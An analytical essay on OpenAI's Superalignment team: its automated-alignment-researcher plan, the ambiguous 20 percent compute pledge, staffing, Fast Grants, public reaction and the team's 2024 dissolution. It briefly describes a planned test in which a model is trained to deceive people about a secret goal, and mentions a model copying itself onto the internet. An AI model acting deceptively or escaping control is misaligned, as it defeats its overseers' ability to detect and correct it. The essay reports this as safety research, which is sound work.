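Superalignment gave alignment research a few extra staff, about $10 million in external grants and much less computing power than OpenAI had promised. Measuring its effect on how urgent people considered AI safety requires different evidence, because the announcement could change minds whether or not OpenAI kept its promises.

### The plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Jan Leike explained the plan in two podcast interviews that summer, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* and one with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He expected AI to take over one kind of task after another, such as writing the code for an experiment and then suggesting what to try next, rather than replace researchers one at a time. Once AI did 99 percent or more of the work, he thought, the people doing the rest would get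 about a hundred times as much research done.

The first step was to train such a system, with other AI systems helping people to judge its work, as in OpenAI's 2022 plan. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight. For example, a person looking for every bug in a long program will miss some, but can fairly easily check a suspected bug that an AI points out. Since people could never check everything, the team also studied generalisation, meaning here whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can judge also behaves well on tasks they can't. In its experiments, the team split sets of problems into easy ones, which a small model got right, and hard ones. It then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the whole set when people could supervise only the easy part.

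Next, the team would check whether the training had worked, using tests that had to be kept separate from it, because a model trained on a test can pass it without being aligned. OpenAI planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying features inside the model. In an early attempt to automate the search inside a model, GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual neurons did in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Leike admitted that the explanations generally weren't very good, but the method could cover every neuron and score its own results.

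The third step was to stress-test the whole process. The team would train a model to deceive people and see whether its own methods caught the deception. The model would have a harmless secret goal, such as getting someone to say a particular phrase.

If all this worked, the automated researcher would start aligning its successors. Leike wanted to know within about two years which techniques to use, to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three, and to have solved the main technical problems by mid-2027. He said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the deadline.

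Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the concern that a system creative enough to do the research, and able to plan ahead, might already be dangerous, a difficulty OpenAI had acknowledged in its 2022 plan. Leike called this an empirical question. He thought people could break research into small tasks that required no long-term goals, and that OpenAI could measure whether its models became useful for research before they became good at, for example, copying themselves onto the internet. The automated researcher also wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products, so OpenAI could accept a slower or clumsier system if it was easier to trust.

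According to Leike, OpenAI had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not very useful". The plan therefore depended on someone building more capable models, which matters for whether the plan made people more or less worried about AI development.

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the problem over the next four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that this meant a fifth of all the compute OpenAI already had access to or had ordered. It did not include chips ordered later.

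Leike said OpenAI wanted a commitment large enough to show it was serious. He thought a much larger one would have made people ask whether the company could still train leading models. He called the commitment the largest single investment in alignment so far, and thought it might exceed all the others combined.

OpenAI did not explain how to count the 20 percent. One person who knew the team's work told Fortune's AI editor that it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the total in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the computing power OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total capacity then doubled annually. Both numbers are invented.

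| Reading of the promise | First year | Second and third years | Fourth year | Share of all OpenAI's computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 each | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 each | 5 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1.5 | 1.5 each | 15.5 | 1.3% |

So the promise of 20 percent could have required little more than 1 percent of OpenAI's computing over the period. Few people described it that way. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and Wiblin introduced the programme in similar terms. Any impression the promise made in 2023 probably came from people believing that OpenAI had committed more computing than it had.

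One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable AI by much more than its spending on alignment. Leike instead compared the promise with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment, and said the increase was "not just like a 3x, but a lot more than that".

### What the team received

The team never got close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people who knew its work and spoke to Kahn. Its computing power came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike publicly supported their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

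Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI. Without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems dated from the start. If that is right, the programme added little computing power even in the months when OpenAI's leaders were most united behind it.

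According to Tech Brew's summary, a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 found that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. The summary doesn't make clear whether this is a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of the larger total it had later.

The figure of 1 to 2 percent doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the team would have received about that much in its first year if OpenAI had always planned to deliver most of the computing in the fourth. But Kahn's source said that nobody had told the team which schedule applied, and OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three years left.

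OpenAI maintains that it has kept its promise. In a letter to American senators, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would continue to uphold the 20 percent commitment over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). In a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, Altman wrote that the computing was for "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither said how much of it OpenAI had used.

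Altman was right that the promise had never been only to one team. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI described the new team as its main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. Leike had told Wiblin that the computing power was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the Superalignment team might invent a method, and a team with more engineering experience might use most of the computing power to run it on a large model. OpenAI could therefore have given the Superalignment team 2 percent and still have used much more computing power on aligning superintelligence elsewhere in the company.

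However, Altman's version of the promise is broader than the 2023 original, which was to work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described its efforts to make ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. Computing that OpenAI used to stop ChatGPT from helping with crimes would count as a safety effort in Altman's sense, but OpenAI would have needed most of it anyway to sell the product.

Some of the team's 1 to 2 percent of computing would have gone to alignment anyway too, because OpenAI already had a group doing similar research. By Leike's comparison, 20 percent was much more than three times the earlier share, which would put that share well below 7 percent. Superalignment may therefore have received more than OpenAI's alignment researchers had before, or less. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure probably also included work on ChatGPT and GPT-4. The extra computing could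 have been anything from nothing to the whole 1 to 2 percent.

The main result Kahn credits to the team is a December 2023 paper in which researchers used a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of his sources said that a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Staff

The team had about 20 people in July 2023 and was in large part an existing group with a new name. Leike told AXRP that OpenAI's alignment team used to have two halves. One worked on OpenAI's current models, and its work had since moved to other teams. The other, called scalable alignment, worked on problems that future systems might cause, which was "basically" what Superalignment now did. Researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI also joined the team.

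Leike expected to hire at least ten people by the end of 2023, which would have brought the team to about 30, and thought the team was unlikely to exceed 100 people by 2027. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it had about 25 people, not counting Leike and Sutskever, who had already left. Including them, the team had grown by about seven people in ten months.

The increase of seven is small beside the 500 or so technical safety researchers that MATS counted in early 2024, and not all of it can be credited to the programme. McAleese's estimates imply that the field's technical staff grew by 26 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, a group of 20 would have reached about 24 in ten months, which leaves three of the 27 to attribute to the programme. Both headcounts are rounded, so the true figure could easily be zero or ten. The estimate also leaves out anyone the team hired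 who had left by May.

Transfers within OpenAI may have mattered more than hiring. A researcher who moved to Superalignment from a team working on capabilities added as much to alignment as a new recruit, and some of the original 20 had made such a move. The most prominent was Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who made the problem his main research focus but played no part in running the team after November 2023.

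A much larger group at OpenAI worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings. By Leike's rough count, it had grown from between three and five people to more than 100 in two years. He told AXRP that ChatGPT had become a big product that needed a lot of this work. If these people count as alignment staff, ChatGPT added far more of them than Superalignment did. Many safety researchers would not count them, because the work also makes a product more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to fund it.

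The programme could also have increased staff at other organisations. Leike said that most of the people he wanted to hire had never worked on alignment, partly because so few people had, and that machine-learning skills mattered more than alignment experience. He encouraged good applicants he couldn't hire to try Google DeepMind, Anthropic or a university, where they would be counted in another organisation's staff. However, applications to MATS and the founding dates of new organisations show no clear jump after July 2023.

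Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that by August 2024 only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI, a broader group than Superalignment (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who had left included Collin Burns, who had led much of the generalisation research, and the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan to automate alignment, Leike, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, all of whom left within about two years of publishing it. Leaving OpenAI did not necessarily mean leaving the field, and Kokotajlo said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

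### The Fast Grants

OpenAI announced the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the programme offered universities, non-profits and individuals grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field.

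Demand for the grants far exceeded supply. One winner put the acceptance rate below 2 percent in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), which would mean more than 2,500 applications if the programme made 50 grants. Winners have reason to emphasise how selective a grant was, and generous grants attract applicants who want funding for work they already do. Still, the response suggests that by early 2024 outside research was limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of interest.

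The updated totals in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* include $9.9 million for the Fast Grants in 2024, about 9 percent of the $111 million counted that year. None of it appears in the total for 2023.

Some of this money might have reached AI safety without Superalignment. A commenter under *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* noted that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. Schmidt's philanthropy had already contributed to the AI Safety Fund that October, so he was willing to fund the field through other channels. If he would have given this money anyway, the programme added at most $5 million, or less than 5 percent of the 2024 total.

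OpenAI's half of the Fast Grants money is more likely to have depended on the programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, wrote that he was excited "to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for his support (Aschenbrenner, in *Superalignment Fast Grants*). This suggests the initiative came from inside the team. But according to the AI Security Institute, OpenAI later gave £5.6 million to the British government's Alignment Project, which was more than its share of the Fast Grants, after the Superalignment team had disbanded. OpenAI might therefore have funded outside researchers at some point even if the team had never existed, though probably not in early 2024.

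The programme more clearly influenced which research the money funded. One listed topic was how a strong model generalises from a weaker supervisor, the subject of the team's paper that month. But the list also included interpretability, which many other funders supported. The Oxford grant funded a doctoral student's interpretability research in an established group, and the student might well have found other funding.

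### Alarm and reassurance

In the announcement, OpenAI warned of extinction and admitted that it had no way to control superintelligence, which could have made people more worried. It also told successful machine-learning researchers that this was their "time to make the switch" to alignment. Leike said the promise of computing power showed that the company took the problem seriously, because nobody had forced OpenAI to make it.

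Wiblin, for example, took the announcement this way. A few weeks later, he told his listeners that the programme had a "frankly bizarre likelihood" of being among the decade's most important events. He said it had created a lot of buzz because of the computing power, the four-year goal and Leike's belief that the team had a real chance of meeting it. He hoped the interview would bring the team many good applicants.

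But Superalignment did not cause 80,000 Hours' turn towards AI. Wiblin said that he and two colleagues had realised in March how many important developments the podcast had never covered, and had been working through the backlog since. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out that month. Without Superalignment, he would probably have made an episode on another AI topic instead.

Leike did not credit his own programme with the change in public debate either. A listener wrote that ChatGPT had prompted "a flurry of concerns about safety" and asked whether its release had made extinction more or less likely. Leike thought it would probably have been better to release ChatGPT a little later, but he was very happy with how much it had shifted the conversation about AI risk. He thought the public would have discovered how good language models were sooner or later. He was speaking about two weeks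 after the Superalignment announcement, which was too early to judge the programme's effects, though he had good reason to notice any.

The same announcement could also have made people less worried, and Leike understood how. Asked about people who argue that alignment is impossible, he said they indirectly helped him recruit by drawing attention to the problem. If researchers said it was easy, he thought, people would conclude that they didn't have to worry about it. He also disliked the opposite extreme, because people who think a problem is hopeless tend to give up.

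Leike was very hopeful about the plan. He told Wiblin that it was "pretty likely going to work", and told AXRP that he had become much more optimistic over the previous two years. An official who heard only that might have felt less need to regulate AI. But Leike also said that regulation had to address the lack of legal limits on training very powerful systems, that OpenAI should not judge its own success, and that independent auditors should check its work. The Superalignment announcement also called for "new institutions for governance".

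The plan could also reassure people more subtly, by making further development seem acceptable. Leike called it "somewhat crazy" because it used AI to solve a problem that AI developers were creating. It also gave developers a safety reason to build better models, since GPT-4 wasn't good enough to do the research. Leike did not present this as an argument for going faster. He thought competitors and new companies would continue even if OpenAI stopped, so the best he could do was make as much progress on alignment as possible in the time available.

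Leike worried about how a partial success might affect a company's decisions. He described to the AXRP podcast a situation in which a capable system is probably aligned, a few experts still have doubts, and releasing it would earn a billion dollars a week. The company waits a week, then another, and the experts still can't settle the question. He thought nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was unsafe. An alignment programme could do harm by producing just enough evidence to justify a release, which is why he wanted much better ways to measure alignment.

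Listeners' questions to Wiblin show that the announcement had not reassured everyone. Besides the question about computing power, one listener asked how much risk of human extinction OpenAI would accept in a large training run, and another wanted OpenAI to commit not to release systems above some level of ability until scientists broadly agreed that they were aligned. Wiblin also mentioned people campaigning to slow AI down so that Leike's team and others would have more time. However, people who send questions to a podcast about the world's most pressing problems are more worried than most, so they would be among the last to be reassured.

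There is little sign that the announcement either reassured or alarmed ministers and the wider public, the groups in which reassurance would matter most. The British government continued with its summit and institute after July without mentioning the programme, and searches about existential risk kept falling after their spring peak. The announcement most clearly affected people who already followed AI safety, and it seems to have encouraged them to join the work more than it alarmed or reassured them.

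### The end of the team

The team's dissolution produced much better evidence of official concern than its launch had. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI's critics took the reorganisation as another sign that the company wasn't serious about safety.

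Two months later, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman. The first of their 12 questions was whether OpenAI planned to honour its 20 percent promise and, if not, how much it was spending on safety research. They cited the original announcement and Kahn's article. No such documentary link has been found for 2023, when officials gave their reasons for acting without naming Superalignment.

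The five senators' first question was about Superalignment, but they also asked about cybersecurity, outside testing and agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI separately that summer about its non-disclosure agreements, citing an open letter from employees and reports of rushed safety tests. The five senators would probably have written to OpenAI even if Superalignment had never existed.

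OpenAI made several changes around this time, and it is hard to say which of them the dissolution caused. It set up a safety and security committee in May. In a July letter, the senators asked whether OpenAI would let the government test its next model before release, and on 1 August Altman said that the company was working on such an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. He described talks that were already under way, so the letter may have prompted only the announcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also promised, in response to Leike, to "keep elevating" safety work. As Kahn described it, they wanted to concentrate more on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to control future ones. Superalignment had been set up to do the latter kind of research.

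Two former staff members, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Goldman reported that they accused OpenAI of opposing the bill in bad faith. Saunders is listed among the contributors to the Fast Grants. Kokotajlo had doubts about the company before the dissolution and had resigned in April.

A former employee named Campbell described how the team ended in court testimony in May 2026 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The article dates the team's end to the end of 2024, but Kahn reported it within days in May 2024, so the later date is probably a mistake.

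In a strict counterfactual sense, the programme was partly responsible for this attention, because without it OpenAI would not have made the promise it failed to keep. But all of the attention came too late to contribute to the surge of 2023, and it did not arise in the way that defenders of automated alignment have in mind. The senators were concerned that OpenAI had promised to spend heavily on safety and apparently hadn't, not that it planned to automate alignment research. Their letter does not mention automation, and a broken promise to fund any other kind of safety research would probably have worried them just as much.

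### Automated alignment in 2025 and 2026

Later efforts to automate alignment could provide a second test of whether such programmes attract money and staff or make officials more concerned, but only if a programme had a clear starting date and any increase in resources or concern followed it without another obvious cause. The big increases of 2025 and 2026 don't meet these conditions. AI models had become much more useful for research by then, so any safety group could automate part of its work with them without announcing a programme. The same improvement also gave donors and governments other reasons to act.

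Funding rose fastest. Coefficient Giving observed that better models had made safety research easier. This is fairly close to the idea behind automated alignment, but Coefficient Giving was describing what researchers could already do with AI tools, not responding to a company's plan for an automated researcher.

The Alignment Project is the closest link between OpenAI and the later funding. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the project's £27 million, but the fund as a whole isn't an automated-alignment programme, and its 60 successful projects cover subjects from mathematics to economics. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so interest in alignment research didn't depend on the Superalignment team.

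OpenAI's public attitude had also changed. Tech Brew reported that when the New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". Altman said only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Spending on alignment rose across the field while OpenAI, which had done the most to publicise automated alignment, was talking about it less.

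Official and public concern also rose, especially in 2026, but the automation people feared was AI improving itself. Leike's account of the original plan shows why this is hard to separate from automating alignment research. He told AXRP that alignment research was partly ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments, and partly deciding which experiments would help with alignment. He expected AI to become good at the first part anyway, and saw his team's job as automating the second. Automating the first part would also help people trying to make AI more capable, but Leike argued that alignment would gain more because its research community was so much smaller.

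If that argument is wrong, a plan to automate alignment might reasonably make people more worried, because it would bring self-improving AI closer. Jacob Coxon's complaint about trying to "speedrun" alignment may have been partly about such plans. But companies would have had strong commercial reasons to automate AI research even if nobody had proposed automating alignment.
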